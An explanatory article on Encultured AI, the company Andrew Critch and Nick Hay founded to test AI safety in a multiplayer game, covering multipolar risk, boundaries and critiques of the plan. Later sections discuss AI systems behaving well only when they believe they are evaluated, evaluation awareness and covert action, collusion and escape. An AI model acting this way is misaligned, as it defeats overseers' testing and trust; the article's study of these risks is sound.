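# Encultured AI: the company Andrew Critch and Nick Hay founded to test AI safety in a video game

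## The founders and the problem they wanted to work on

Encultured AI is a small American company that Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, founded in 2021 with Nick Hay, a computer scientist. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that the directors must weigh alongside profit. In August 2022 the founders announced a multiplayer video game in which researchers could test how well AI systems live alongside people. By 2024 they had turned to healthcare, trading as HealthcareAgents, and Critch's website later listed another product, theMultiplicity.ai. They started the company out of concern for existential safety (they write "x-safety"), meaning work to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a comparably irreversible loss. Most of the public record comes from the founders, which limits how much an outsider can check.

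### Critch and Hay

Critch studied for his PhD in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, from 2008 to 2013. SCAI's *Andrew CRITCH* (2023), a biography from a Singapore government conference, describes his subject as applying algebraic geometry to machine learning models. While a student, he cofounded the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. He then spent about a year as an algorithmic trader at Jane Street Capital in New York. In 2015 he joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control, and in 2017 he moved to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). MATS's *Andrew Critch*, a profile from a training program for AI safety researchers, describes his focus there as societal-scale safety and governance.

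At both institutes he worked on open-source game theory, the study of how programs behave toward one another when each can read the other's code. He also founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that handles operations for research groups, and designed the procedure that the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to turn a panel's assessments into grants.

Hay came from New Zealand to Berkeley for a PhD under Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher. The Org's *Nick Hay* gives his research question as how an agent can learn to control its own computations. For example, a program that plays Go can simulate many possible continuations before it moves, but each simulation takes time, so it must decide which to run next and when to stop. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay and Russell (2012) proposed choosing simulations by how much they should improve the eventual decision. Go programs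 of the period chose them using a rule from "bandit" problems, in which a gambler divides coins among slot machines and every pull counts toward the winnings. In Go, only the move finally played counts. Hay and Russell's rules of thumb beat the bandit-based ones on one-shot decisions.

Hay then joined the AI company Vicarious, where he co-wrote the paper most relevant to Encultured. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) start with the example of a household robot that cooks the family pet because it has learned that the animal is nutritious but not that the family loves it. One common proposal is to have machines learn human values by observing what people do, but such a machine has to start with some guess about those values, and it can do damage while the guess is poor. Sarma and Hay divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social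 and cultural evolution, and propose the mammalian part as a better starting guess. They draw on affective neuroscience, which traces emotions such as attachment, fear and playfulness to brain structures that mammals share. A machine that started with mammalian values might need fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes.

The 2016 paper contains no experiment and describes its decomposition as informal. A follow-up, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), extends the idea toward AI system design but is still a research proposal. Encultured's founders cited the 2016 paper when planning their game.

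### From one AI system to many

Critch's side of the idea took shape in 2020, when he and David Krueger, then at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. Most technical work on catastrophic AI risk had been about one AI system with one person or organization in charge of it. The aim was to avoid loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions harm them. Critch and Krueger thought this picture was too narrow, and they organized 29 research directions by how many people and how many machines each involves.

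They treat every use of AI as delegation, in which people hand a task to a machine. When one person, or one institution that acts as a unit, instructs one AI system, they call it single/single delegation. When many parties instruct many systems, they call it multi/multi. In between are cases where one party instructs several systems or several parties instruct one.

Critch and Krueger expect the single/single case to be short-lived. Once someone has a powerful system that follows instructions, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups have strong reasons to build their own. A safety method that works for one owner and one machine would then be used among many owners and machines, which it was not designed for.

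Critch and Krueger give evidence both for and against the idea that people would cope. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. The evidence against is the stock market "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, which arose from competing firms' trading algorithms acting on one another. Critch and Krueger don't predict which precedent will hold, but they make the value judgment that it is wise to work out the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers.

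One of their scenarios contains an early version of Encultured's concerns. In it, idealistic founders set up autonomous corporations to make finance or manufacturing more efficient, and such corporations spread into mining, oil and forestry. If some combination of them could sustain and expand an economy without people, humanity would lose its "trade leverage" over them. An economy that didn't need human customers might use up the breathable air, drinkable water and food that people need, since machines can run without them.

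Critch expanded the scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, posted on the forum LessWrong on March 31, 2021. The term "multipolar" is older than the post. In *Multipolar Scenarios*, Raemon and Dakara define a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, and point to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Multipolar risk is therefore danger that arises from many AI systems and institutions interacting.

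In Critch's story, software firms begin selling tools that automate management, and companies that decline to use them fall behind. The most automated companies come to trade mainly with each other, forming what he calls a "production web". They also sell goods to people so cheaply that regulators cannot show any harm. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them.

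For example, an automated materials company might sell steel to an automated manufacturer, which makes robots. A construction company buys the robots and builds power stations for a utility, which sells electricity back to the materials company and the others. At first people buy much of the steel and power. But automated customers close deals in seconds and order more every month, so a supplier that favors them grows faster than one that waits for human buyers. Eventually these companies can keep growing by selling only to each other.

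Suppose an inspector tests each company's AI separately and finds that it fills its orders, keeps honest books and stops when told to. Suppose also that the farms along a river fail once industry takes more than 40 percent of the water. Each of the four companies takes 15 percent, well under the limit, but together they take 60 percent. Testing the systems one at a time would not reveal that total, or the shrinking share of output that people still buy, because both are properties of the ring as a whole. Shutting down the worst offender would not help for long, because a competitor would take over its orders.

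This is what Critch means by a "robust agent-agnostic process". The process is robust because it carries on when one participant drops out, and agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who performs which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the others keep going, whoever is in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, wrote, under the username tkgilbert, that one should look at a market's structure, such as its monopolies, regulation and unions, before looking at particular firms. Critch retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves, and it ended the same way each time. Because he wrote every version himself, the stories illustrate the claim but don't test it.

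Adding more AI systems to do the checking may not solve the problem. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, points out that when many agents share the same weaknesses, one unusual input can make them all fail at once. They then reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence, which looks to a human supervisor like successful cross-checking. This failure differs from the production web, in which every company may be working exactly as its maker intended, but testing one agent at a time would miss both.

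A reader of Critch's post asked why a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders, and which was just as automated and efficient as the others, would end up using its resources against the people who own it. The story does not really answer this, because its companies run on opaque objectives tuned for productivity. They are misaligned from the start, so it is unclear how much of the disaster competition caused. The river example suggests a partial reply. Each company could serve its owners loyally and still take its 15 percent, because restraint by one company would not save the farms. But the owners also need the food, and they could agree on a limit, much as governments did to protect the ozone layer. Whether multipolar risk is a separate problem, or mostly disappears once individual systems do what people want, depends a good deal on whether people can still make such agreements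 when business moves at machine speed. Neither Critch's post nor his work with Krueger settles that.

Critch did not think one had to choose between the two approaches. He wanted AI systems with strong preferences against pushing people aside, and he also wanted less competitive pressure and more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. He worried in 2021 that there was almost no overlap between the researchers who thought technically about extinction and those who thought technically about groups of interacting agents.

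### Why a company

In October 2024, Critch explained why he had not kept writing papers. He began working on the AI control problem in 2012 by building and financing a community that took it seriously. While at MIRI, he concluded that multipolar risks would be even more neglected because they are harder to make testable. He worked on them first through open-source game theory and then through video game environments built around caretaking. He said it "sadly" took him most of the years from 2012 to 2021 to see that he should be working on "for-profit feedback loops".

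He meant products that help the people who pay for them, so that the company can grow and help more people. A paper doesn't bring in income this way, so researchers must find new money for the next one and then persuade somebody else to act. Critch also expected successful businesses to lobby for rules that protected the people they served. If the danger lies in how companies trade and compete, it makes some sense to go into business to change that.

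His main example was ChatGPT. He wrote that shipping GPT-4 as a product anyone could use did far more to get advanced AI taken seriously in AI policy than all the earlier arguments and reports. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so it cannot have been among his reasons in 2021. OpenAI also had far more money than Encultured, and its success set off the kind of commercial race that the production web story warns about. The example supports the view that products change opinion faster than reports do, but it gives little reason to expect that a small company's product would do the same, or that opinion would shift toward safety.

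Encultured AI was formed to resist competitive pressure but also has to survive it, so its legal form matters. Gleanmark's *MULTIPLICITY Trademark* lists the owner as Encultured AI, PBC, which stands for public benefit corporation. Under Delaware's version of this form, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. The law does not say how much weight each should get. Directors fulfill this duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and within reason, even if it favors profit. Stockholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, but members of the public cannot.

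So the public benefit corporation form lets directors give up profit for safety but rarely requires them to. Much larger AI companies use it too. NYU Law (2026) reports that OpenAI converted into a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic treated the form as only a first step and added a trust with a say in choosing its directors. The form gives directors some protection from their own shareholders, but it doesn't protect them from competitors that cut corners.

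It is not clear what else, if anything, holds Encultured to its purpose. The company's announcement of the game quotes principles from its homepage but does not mention the purpose clause of its charter or the state where it is incorporated. A reader quoted the homepage's mission, to promote "the long-term survival and flourishing of humanity and other sentient life", and asked who sat on the board, who the investors were and what would happen when money and mission conflicted. No answer appears in the thread.

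### When the company began

Encultured was founded in 2021, according to two sources that probably both rely on the founders. A copy of Critch's CV preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Andrew Critch* lists him as chief executive and cofounder from that year. Protocol Labs, a technology company that lists Encultured on its jobs board, gives the same year and places the company in Oakland, California. Neither source gives a month. The CV also puts HealthcareAgents and theMultiplicity.ai on the same "2021 – present" line, but those dates are for Critch's job and don't show when the products began.

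Critch worked full-time at CHAI from 2017 to 2021. According to Foresight Institute's *Andrew Critch*, as of spring 2022 he was working full-time as Encultured's chief executive and spending about a day a week on Berkeley. How much the founders did on the company before then is unknown. They announced the company that August, publishing a first planning post on August 8 and a second on August 11, and announced the game later that month. When a reader of the first post congratulated Critch on founding an alignment organization on his own, the reply was that he had founded it with Nick Hay.

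## What the platform was meant to test

Critch and Hay planned the tests before choosing the product. In its first planning post, Encultured AI proposed a platform of simulated environments and tasks, with tools for building more. Researchers inside and outside the company would use it to create benchmarks, which are fixed tasks or environments with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. The platform would also connect to consumer products, so researchers could run experiments with real users who knew they were taking part. The founders expected more and more researchers to move into safety work over the next decade or so, and they wanted increasingly hard tests to be ready.

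### Three groups of safety topics

The founders sorted safety topics by how much "existential attention" each one gets, meaning attention from professional AI researchers who think explicitly about how their work affects existential safety. The term excludes attention from philosophers who worry about extinction and from AI researchers who don't think about it.

The founders called four topics that already had this attention "trending": trustworthiness, preference learning (teaching AI systems what people want), interpretability (understanding what goes on inside them) and robustness (making sure they still work in new situations). As an example of preference learning research, Encultured AI cites in an appendix a widely used 2017 technique by Paul Christiano and colleagues. The founders thought the world would be better if at least a fifth of AI researchers switched to these topics. They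 also had a commercial motive, since they believed the most valuable products are truthful and reliable.

They called two other topics "emerging" because the people who studied them as AI research barely overlapped with the people who worried about them as existential risks. One is cooperative AI, research on helping people and AI systems cooperate while preventing AI systems from colluding against people. The appendix cites a result by Scott Emmons, a PhD student of Stuart Russell's, that agents with identical goals don't necessarily cooperate in a stable way. At least 36 percent of simple symmetric games have this problem, so a robot with exactly the same goals as its owner may still work badly with its owner.

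The other emerging topic is shared control of one AI system by people with different values, such as rival geopolitical factions. One of the few working examples was Ken Goldberg's "telegardening" project, in which many web users steered the same gardening robot. Critch and Hay found essentially no technical research on whether sharing control would reduce existential risk.

This sorting is the founders' judgment, and an outsider could not fully repeat it because they counted some researchers as open to existential safety based on private conversations. The sorting also dates quickly. For example, Cooperative AI now has its own foundation, whose first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), covers the dangers of interacting AI systems at length.

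The founders called the two remaining topics, life-aligned helpers and culturally grounded AI, "missing". AI researchers had studied both from various angles, but rarely or never with extinction in mind. Culture looks closer to "emerging" by the founders' rule, because the appendix cites work on social norms by Gillian Hadfield and others who had AI alignment in mind. The appendix lists no research on life-aligned helpers.

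### Life-aligned helpers

AI theory often treats an agent as something abstract, with goals and possible actions but no body. The founders wanted to test how well AI systems look after things that are more like living creatures, and they named four properties of such creatures.

The first is soft embodiment. People have soft bodies, and a machine that handles them must not crush or tear them. Engineers who build prosthetic limbs and surgical robots already work on this, but they don't usually consider what it means for existential safety.

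Living things can also be healthy or sick at several scales. A person can have a diseased organ, a bad marriage or an unhealthy community, and the founders doubted that the word "health" applies to all of these by coincidence. They wanted benchmarks that test whether an AI system can help at several scales at once. This would be hard to score, because the scales can conflict. A quarantine protects a town but may make the people inside it lonely and depressed, so somebody has to decide how to weigh the protection against the harm.

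Living systems are also imperfect, in the sense that they are not optimal for any simple goal. This matters for machines that learn what people want by watching them. If a man smokes when he is anxious, a system designed to assume that he always acts in his own best interest will infer that he wants to smoke, and may buy him cigarettes.

The founders wrote the most about boundaries, the physical or social limits within which a living system functions, such as a cell membrane, a home or a taboo. About two weeks earlier, in *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), Critch had described a boundary as a kind of membrane that separates a living system from its surroundings. He added that where it lies isn't entirely up to the system.

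His argument there comes from the mathematics of bargaining, where the outcome depends on what each side gets if talks fail. The Nash solution, for example, picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over that fallback. Suppose two neighbors are dividing 100 coins, and both get nothing if they disagree. If the first neighbor's share is x, the product x(100 − x) is largest when x is 50, so they split the coins evenly. Now suppose the first neighbor can threaten, at no cost, to wreck the other's shed, worth 20 coins, if talks fail. The product becomes x(120 − x), which is largest when x is 60, so the threat gains him ten coins. If the shed were safe from him, the split would stay even. Critch argues that people need a protected place to walk away to, which for many is their home.

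The planning post applies this idea to a standard problem in AI safety, limiting the harm an AI system does. Researchers had tried penalizing side effects, or designing the system not to pursue its goal harder than necessary. The founders thought "respect boundaries" would often be a more specific instruction.

An invented example, which is not Encultured's, shows the difference. In a village game, an AI helper needs ten logs to mend Mara's roof. It can cut down ten trees in the common wood, or climb Tom's fence while he is out and take his woodpile. One scoring rule penalizes side effects by deducting a point for every square of the map that changes, apart from the roof. The trees stand on ten squares and the woodpile on one, so the helper takes the woodpile. Another rule deducts ten points whenever the helper enters someone's yard without permission, so the helper cuts down the trees. If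 Tom opens his gate and offers the wood, the second rule deducts nothing for taking it, though the same square changes. A designer could fix the first rule by deducting more for Tom's logs, but the rule would then have to take account of who owns them.

The boundary rule has problems too. If Tom has collapsed in his kitchen, the helper should go in without asking. And if those ten trees were the last in the wood, the village has no fuel for the winter, even though the helper never crossed a fence. The overused river in Critch's kind of multipolar story is similar. A reader of *«Boundaries», Part 1* also objected that many boundaries are arbitrary or wrong, and that a useful theory must show when to ignore them. Critch published a formal definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* in October 2022, more than two months after the planning post. It defines a boundary, roughly, as a layer that any influence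 between the inside and the outside has to pass through. This could help a program locate Tom's fence, but it doesn't settle when the helper may cross it.

### The evidence from biology

The founders believed that the principles for respecting boundaries are simple enough to generalize across species and from cells to societies. Their first evidence was work by Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, on gap junctions, the channels that let ions and small molecules pass directly between neighboring cells. The founders linked to a video of a talk by Levin and wrote that some cancers can be "caused and prevented through the closing and opening" of these channels, without any change to the cells' genes.

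The results of one of Levin's experiments were more complicated. *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos* (Chernet, Fields and Levin, 2015) reports that about 35 percent of frog embryos given a mutated human cancer gene grew tumors. Blocking gap junctions on the same side as the gene lowered that share by 6.6 percentage points, while blocking them on the opposite side lowered it by 15.8 points. Adding channels that stay open, either throughout the embryo or away from the tumor, raised it by 6.4 to 11.4 points.

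So closing the channels reduced cancer and opening them increased it, the reverse of what the founders' wording suggests. The result surprised Chernet and colleagues too, because earlier work had linked cancer to a loss of communication between cells. They cite mice lacking one gap junction protein, which get 25 times as many spontaneous liver tumors. The direction of the effect may depend on the stage of the disease. Massoud, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) conclude in their review, *Gap Junction–Mediated Communication in Melanoma*, that gap junctions suppress early tumors and help late ones spread.

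The claim that healthy cells can turn cancerous without a genetic change has better support, though the evidence involves a different mechanism. *Discovering novel phenotypes with automatically inferred dynamic models* describes tadpoles in which researchers changed the voltage of certain "instructor" cells. In some tadpoles, ordinary pigment cells then multiplied and invaded other tissue, much as melanoma does.

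These experimental results show that signals between cells can influence cancer in frogs. The founders connected this to AI by analogy, describing cancer as "misaligned cellular behavior", but no frog experiment tests whether an AI system that respects fences is safer than one that doesn't. Levin's account of gap junctions also fits poorly with a rule about keeping out. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, he explains that a signal arriving through a gap junction carries no mark of where it came from, so a cell cannot tell its neighbor's signals from its own. The channels partly dissolve the boundaries between cells, which helps the cells act as one larger body. If anything, the analogy suggests that living things need to open their boundaries at the right times as well as defend them.

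Jaak Panksepp, the neuroscientist behind the second piece of evidence, spent almost five decades mapping emotional systems in mammals' brains. According to *Affect before diagnosis* (2026), he did so by damaging or electrically stimulating parts of the brain, giving drugs and measuring brain chemistry in several species. He identified seven systems, which he called seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic/grief and play. The founders mention all but seeking, and describe these six as rules of thumb for managing boundaries between individuals.

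This description fits some of the systems well. Separation distress drives a young animal back toward its mother, and Sarma and Hay note that animals at play often take turns being dominant and submissive. But Panksepp's experiments were about emotions, and the idea that emotions manage boundaries is the founders' interpretation of them. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), Hay and his coauthors also acknowledged "major controversies" in the fields they drew on.

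The mammalian values argument is less directly connected to the experiments. Sarma and Hay suggested testing it by having software infer goals from videos of people and of other mammals, then comparing the results. In 2016 they were waiting for the technology to do this. The founders also linked to videos of people who had learned to live among lions and to handle bees, but said these were illustrations and not strong evidence.

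### Culture and the physics engine

The founders thought that people come to share values much as they learn a language, by picking up a culture in childhood and adding to it as adults. Emotions that all mammals share can't explain why people in different places live so differently. Cats everywhere use much the same body language, while people speak thousands of languages that they have to learn from each other.

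They concluded that researchers should test AI systems in simulations of simple human-like cultures, not only among independent agents. In their view, a system that serves people should account for how people learn values from one another, and it might learn a culture the same way. They also thought developers should watch for AI systems changing the culture around them, because people's values could drift in directions they would not have chosen.

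For example, players in a game might have an unwritten custom of always leaving the last fish in a pond. A newcomer would learn it by watching or by getting scolded. A benchmark could measure how quickly an AI system learns the custom, which would take more than knowing facts about fishing customs, and whether the players still follow it after a month of living alongside the system.

Researchers have since built many tests of culture for language models, but most differ from what the founders planned. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) examined 20 of them and found that they often reduce culture to fixed facts or uniform values, and that some treat a country as a culture. The paper argues that culture is something people do and that it changes over time, which is close to what the founders wanted to test in 2022.

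These aims explain why the founders started with a physics engine, the software that calculates how objects in a virtual world move and collide. They wanted one for "high-bandwidth interactions" between people and AI agents, in which a lot of information passes between them at every moment. In a text chat, an AI system can describe helping someone up, but it can't grip an arm too hard, walk through a door uninvited or copy a gesture. The founders also wanted real people in the tests. In the second planning post, Encultured AI argued that testing whether an AI system can align its values with someone else's is more useful if that someone is a person.

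A physics engine is better suited to soft bodies and fences than to the rest of the list. It can calculate how far an arm bends, but to judge whether a friendship is healthy, researchers would have to rely on what the players did and said.

### A prediction of failure

LessWrong's *Encultured AI (org)* lists only two comments on the planning post, and one of them is Critch's correction that he had a cofounder. The other commenter gave the company a 90 percent chance of failing, though perhaps in a useful way. The commenter gave reasons for doubting the company but didn't explain where the number came from or what would count as failure, so the number is best read as strong doubt.

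One is inner alignment. Training rewards an AI system for good behavior, but the system may end up with some other goal and behave well only because doing so currently serves that goal. Such a system might respect every fence in the village only as long as it believes it is being evaluated. The commenter thought the founders had assumed this problem away, and the post doesn't discuss it.

This seriously limits what a good score could prove, on this platform or in any test based only on behavior, but it is less of a reason not to build the platform. Researchers would still learn something if a system robbed Tom during the test, and they could study a system's inner workings while it plays, since interpretability was on the founders' list. The objection is strongest for the most capable systems, which are the most likely to recognize a test and matter most for existential safety.

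The commenter's other reason was that culture may matter only for AI systems up to about human level. Systems far above that level would have little incentive to care about human customs, just as people care little about the customs of less powerful animals. This goes too far as a prediction about every such system. Sarma and Hay start from the view that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, which would include caring about people's customs. But they concede that an AI system that had solved problems such as food or energy production might find some long-standing human behaviors "no longer needed".

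The objection does hold for a system that follows customs only because it needs people's cooperation. Such a system would score well in any game where the players had something it wanted, but the score would be weak evidence of how it would act once they had nothing to offer. A fairer test would be to make the AI system far stronger than the players and check whether it still left the last fish in the pond. Critch's reply about his cofounder did not address either objection.

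## The video game: the plan, the objections and the outcome

In their second planning post, the founders asked how to get large numbers of people onto the platform. They first considered paying people, but annoying work would make those people's lives a little worse and cost the company more, so they wanted the work to be tolerable. They then decided to offer a service that people would value for its own sake. Its users also had to be people who might not mind a lot of experiments.

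### Six possible services

Critch and Hay considered six kinds of service and judged each on four points. They asked whether the company could grow by following market incentives without drifting from its goals, and whether the service would be a good source of training data. They preferred fields in which powerful countries aren't alarmed by each other's progress, which they called geopolitically stabilizing. They also wanted to test how well AI systems assist people physically, either in reality or in simulation. Their answers, slightly shortened, were:

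| Service | Safe growth | Training data | Geopolitically stabilizing | Tests of physical assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Possibly | Not great | Yes | Yes |
| Social media | Possibly | Good | Not especially | No |
| Education | Harder | Good | Not especially | No |
| Therapy or coaching | Possibly | Tough (privacy) | Unclear | No |
| Healthcare | Yes | Tough (privacy) | Yes | Yes |
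| Video games | Yes | Good | Can be | Yes (simulated) |

The founders saw no good way to involve many users in a farming tool. Social media had plenty of users and suited experiments with language models, but it couldn't easily represent soft bodies. Education was an awkward market because parents and governments pay for it, while people aged 5 to 25 do most of the learning. One country might also see another's AI tutors as propaganda tools. A therapy app would hold sensitive records and, like social media, would leave out physical help.

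Healthcare was nearly the founders' first choice. A company that made prosthetic limbs or other wearable devices would be looking after real people, and the founders rated healthcare slightly above games on geopolitics because countries don't much fear each other's progress in medicine. They rated it below games only on data, which the bureaucracy around privacy laws made hard to get, and they chose games for that reason.

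Games offered simulated bodies and many willing users. Players also pay only for what they find fun, so the founders thought a game company's interests could align very well with giving its customers a good experience. Their four points didn't address whether they knew how to make a game, and readers soon asked about that.

### A test based on fun

Critch and Hay revealed their choice in *Announcing Encultured AI* (2022), posted on August 18 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. They wrote that a world in which many people were having fun in different ways would be a good place to try out AI systems. A new system might spoil the fun by wrecking things in the game, or more subtly by changing the players' culture in ways they disliked. A system that did either probably shouldn't be allowed to act on its own in the real world. If the game succeeded, the founders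 hoped to challenge the top AI labs to have their systems play it "in a way that humans end up endorsing".

A hypothetical example shows how much a lab could learn from this. Suppose 100 AI systems enter the game, and 20 of them would do serious harm if a company released them in the real world. Ten of those 20 spoil the game, and so do 4 of the 80 harmless ones, through clumsiness. Of the 14 that fail, 10 (71 percent) are dangerous, which is a good reason to hold them all back. Of the 86 that pass, 10 (about 12 percent) are dangerous, which is lower than the original 20 percent but still far too high for release. The founders drew a conclusion only about systems that fail, but their challenge to the labs would have little point unless passing were also some evidence of safety.

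The challenge also requires something players endorse, which can differ from what they enjoy. A player might love an AI companion that flatters him and keeps him up late, then wish a month later that he had never met it. To find out what players endorse, researchers would have to ask them afterwards as well as count the hours they played. The announcement contains no scoring rule, so it describes a place to observe AI systems but not yet a benchmark.

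The founders also set out principles that they hoped other game companies would copy. They expected their game to reward cooperation over conflict more than other games do. If players demanded some violence, the founders might allow it, but only if the game also rewarded finding ways to avoid it. They promised that nothing in the game would be capable of conscious suffering. They would also take care to stop any AI system in it from improving itself without limit and escaping onto the internet. They thought both dangers very unlikely with the AI of 2022 and said they would watch for changes. They were committed to keeping the product useful for experiments, however it developed. The first and last principles on the list were about fun, for the staff as well as the players.

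Critch and Hay did not expect the game to save the world and asked readers not to judge it by that standard. Pushing humanity from an unsafe path onto a safe one would take more control over the world than they wanted.

### Would an AI system know it was playing?

One reader commenting on *Announcing Encultured AI* on LessWrong argued that once an AI system realizes it is being tested in a game, its behavior there is almost no evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Members of the public would be playing and wouldn't try to keep the secret, so any system of about human ability would find out. Such a system could also trick gullible strangers more easily than it could trick specialists. If the company let in only a few experts, it would struggle to collect enough training data.

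Another reader agreed about the risk and thought the public game should contain only carefully vetted models, under close surveillance, while researchers tested new models in separate high-security settings. That would be safer, but ordinary players, whose fun was supposed to be the test, would then never interact with the systems that most needed testing.

In 2022 the worry that models would recognize tests was mostly a prediction, but researchers have since measured how well they do it. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. Both people and models found tests easier to spot when the transcript showed an AI agent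 carrying out a task than when it showed a chat, which is a bad sign for a game full of agents. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models acted covertly less often when they believed someone was evaluating them. Models have improved a good deal since then and are probably better at spotting tests.

If 18 of the 20 dangerous systems in the earlier example recognize the test and behave safely during it, 94 systems pass, and 18 of those are dangerous. Passing the game would then lower the estimated chance that a system is dangerous only from 20 percent to 19 percent.

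A failure can also be harder to interpret if the AI system recognizes that it is in a game. People who would never rob a neighbor will raid a rival's castle in a video game, and nobody thinks worse of them. An AI system that does the same may simply have understood the rules. The founders' test partly avoids this problem because the players are real people. If the system destroys what a child has built in the game, the child will be upset even though the building was virtual.

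### What a game can show about more powerful systems

Less than two weeks after the announcement, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland reviewed the company's plan in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022). According to them, Critch was mainly worried about a race between several groups with comparably powerful AI, all close to building systems that could improve themselves. Each group would like to spend longer on safety checks but fears that a rival will deploy first. A standard test that made failures visible could help, and building one would add less to the race than building AI.

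Larsen didn't see how the game would help. He thought people would mostly get one try at making very powerful AI safe, because the hardest problems appear only once a system is strong enough to control the world, when it is too late to learn from them. He expected failures that showed up earlier, in a game, to teach researchers little. He allowed that the game might be really helpful if AI advanced slowly, training did not favor deception, and the failures players noticed were fairly easy to fix.

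The weight of this objection depends on where one expects the danger to come from. Larsen has in mind a single system that becomes too strong to stop. In Critch's production web, many ordinary systems trade with each other and gradually leave people out, and none of them has to be that strong. A shared game world could show this happening among AI systems of modest ability. For example, ten trading agents might buy all the timber in a village before any player could make an offer, even if each agent was polite and kept its bargains.

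But the announcement describes a test in which a single experimental AI enters the game and ruins it. With ten AI traders in the village, players would know that the game was ruined but not which AI to keep out of the real world. The founders would also have needed experiments that added and removed whole groups of agents. They had no way to make labs take part, and could only hope that a popular game would be hard to ignore.

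### Players, profit and addiction

Critch and Hay expected that wanting more players would be "highly aligned" with their long-term goals. A reader asked how they would compete while optimizing for things other than what players want. Someone replied that AI alignment testing might be "straightforwardly upstream" of what players want. That argument makes some sense for AI characters, because players would rather share a world with one that keeps its word and leaves their houses alone, so testing for those qualities would also improve the game.

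The reply works less well for the rest of the business. A reader of the second planning post pointed out that game companies have an incentive to make their games as addictive as they can without putting off new users or provoking a backlash. A company that measured success by hours played would be rewarded for the kind of influence over people that its own test should catch. Paying customers may also get tired of experiments. If a researcher ran a badly behaved AI system for a week to see what it did to the village, the company would learn a lot about safety but lose subscribers.

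Other readers thought the game had to be good for the world regardless of what the experiments produced. One noted that gamers help pay for the development of better computer hardware, which also speeds up AI, and asked whether the company would choose a simple visual style that didn't need expensive machines. Another pointed to Stardew Valley, a farming game, and Satisfactory, in which players build a factory together, and asked what a new cooperative game would add. Those games show that people will buy peaceful games, but they don't let researchers put experimental AI systems among the players, which was the main reason for Encultured's game.

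### Could they make a game?

The most detailed criticism came from a reader who had been on several small teams of first-time game makers, all of which had failed within a month or two. The reader found a lot about AI on the company's website but nothing about what players would do, and saw no job listing for a game designer. The reader estimated about an 80 percent chance that the founders would be shocked by the difficulty and give up within a year.

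Others replied that the team already included a game developer, Brandon Reinhart. According to his biography on the company's site, he started at Epic Games in 1998, working on the shooter Unreal Tournament, and later spent 12 years at Valve, where he worked on Team Fortress 2 and Dota 2. His page on RAWG, a games database, also lists Unreal Tournament, along with Duke Nukem Forever and Artifact. The critic admitted overlooking him but still had no idea what the game was about. One person who replied thought pessimism was a fair starting point for such projects, but that the critic had been too quick to trust a first impression. They added that Critch had several successful projects behind him, though none was a game.

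Reinhart's experience answers the objection that nobody at the company had made a game, but it doesn't show whether this particular game could work. A designer of semi-cooperative games argued that people from established genres tend to underestimate how hard it is to design a game in a new one, where they must work out what the challenge is, why anyone would enjoy it and how to explain it to players. Developers of shooters and arena battles can rely on existing answers to those questions, but Encultured would have to find its own for a game in which the fun depends partly on how unpredictable AI systems behave.

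Several readers suggested cheaper ways to begin:

- The critic who gave the 80 percent figure proposed building AI characters for existing studios in return for permission to run experiments in their games.
- A reader on the EA Forum suggested putting an AI system on a Minecraft or Terraria server, where the players already were.
- Another recommended Veloren, an open-source multiplayer game made largely by hobbyists.
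- A fourth proposed a text-based game, which language models could join easily and for which plenty of free code existed.

Each borrowed game would have limited what the founders could test. A text game has no physical bodies to injure, and Minecraft's blocks are a poor model of an arm. But the founders could have started on the questions about culture and the test of players' fun within months, without first having to make a popular game. If tests in a borrowed game had shown that players' complaints predicted anything about an AI system, they would have had a much better case for building their own. In the threads, the founders don't explain why they preferred to build a game from scratch.

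### What became of it

Little evidence of the work is public. Reinhart is the only team member named in the forum discussion apart from the two founders. Besides his work at Berkeley, Critch spent about half a day a week volunteering for projects such as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, according to his LessWrong profile. The company said in August 2022 that it was hiring, but how many people it hired is unknown. Its undated entry on the Protocol Labs jobs board lists no open positions and refers to "products and services" but not to a game.

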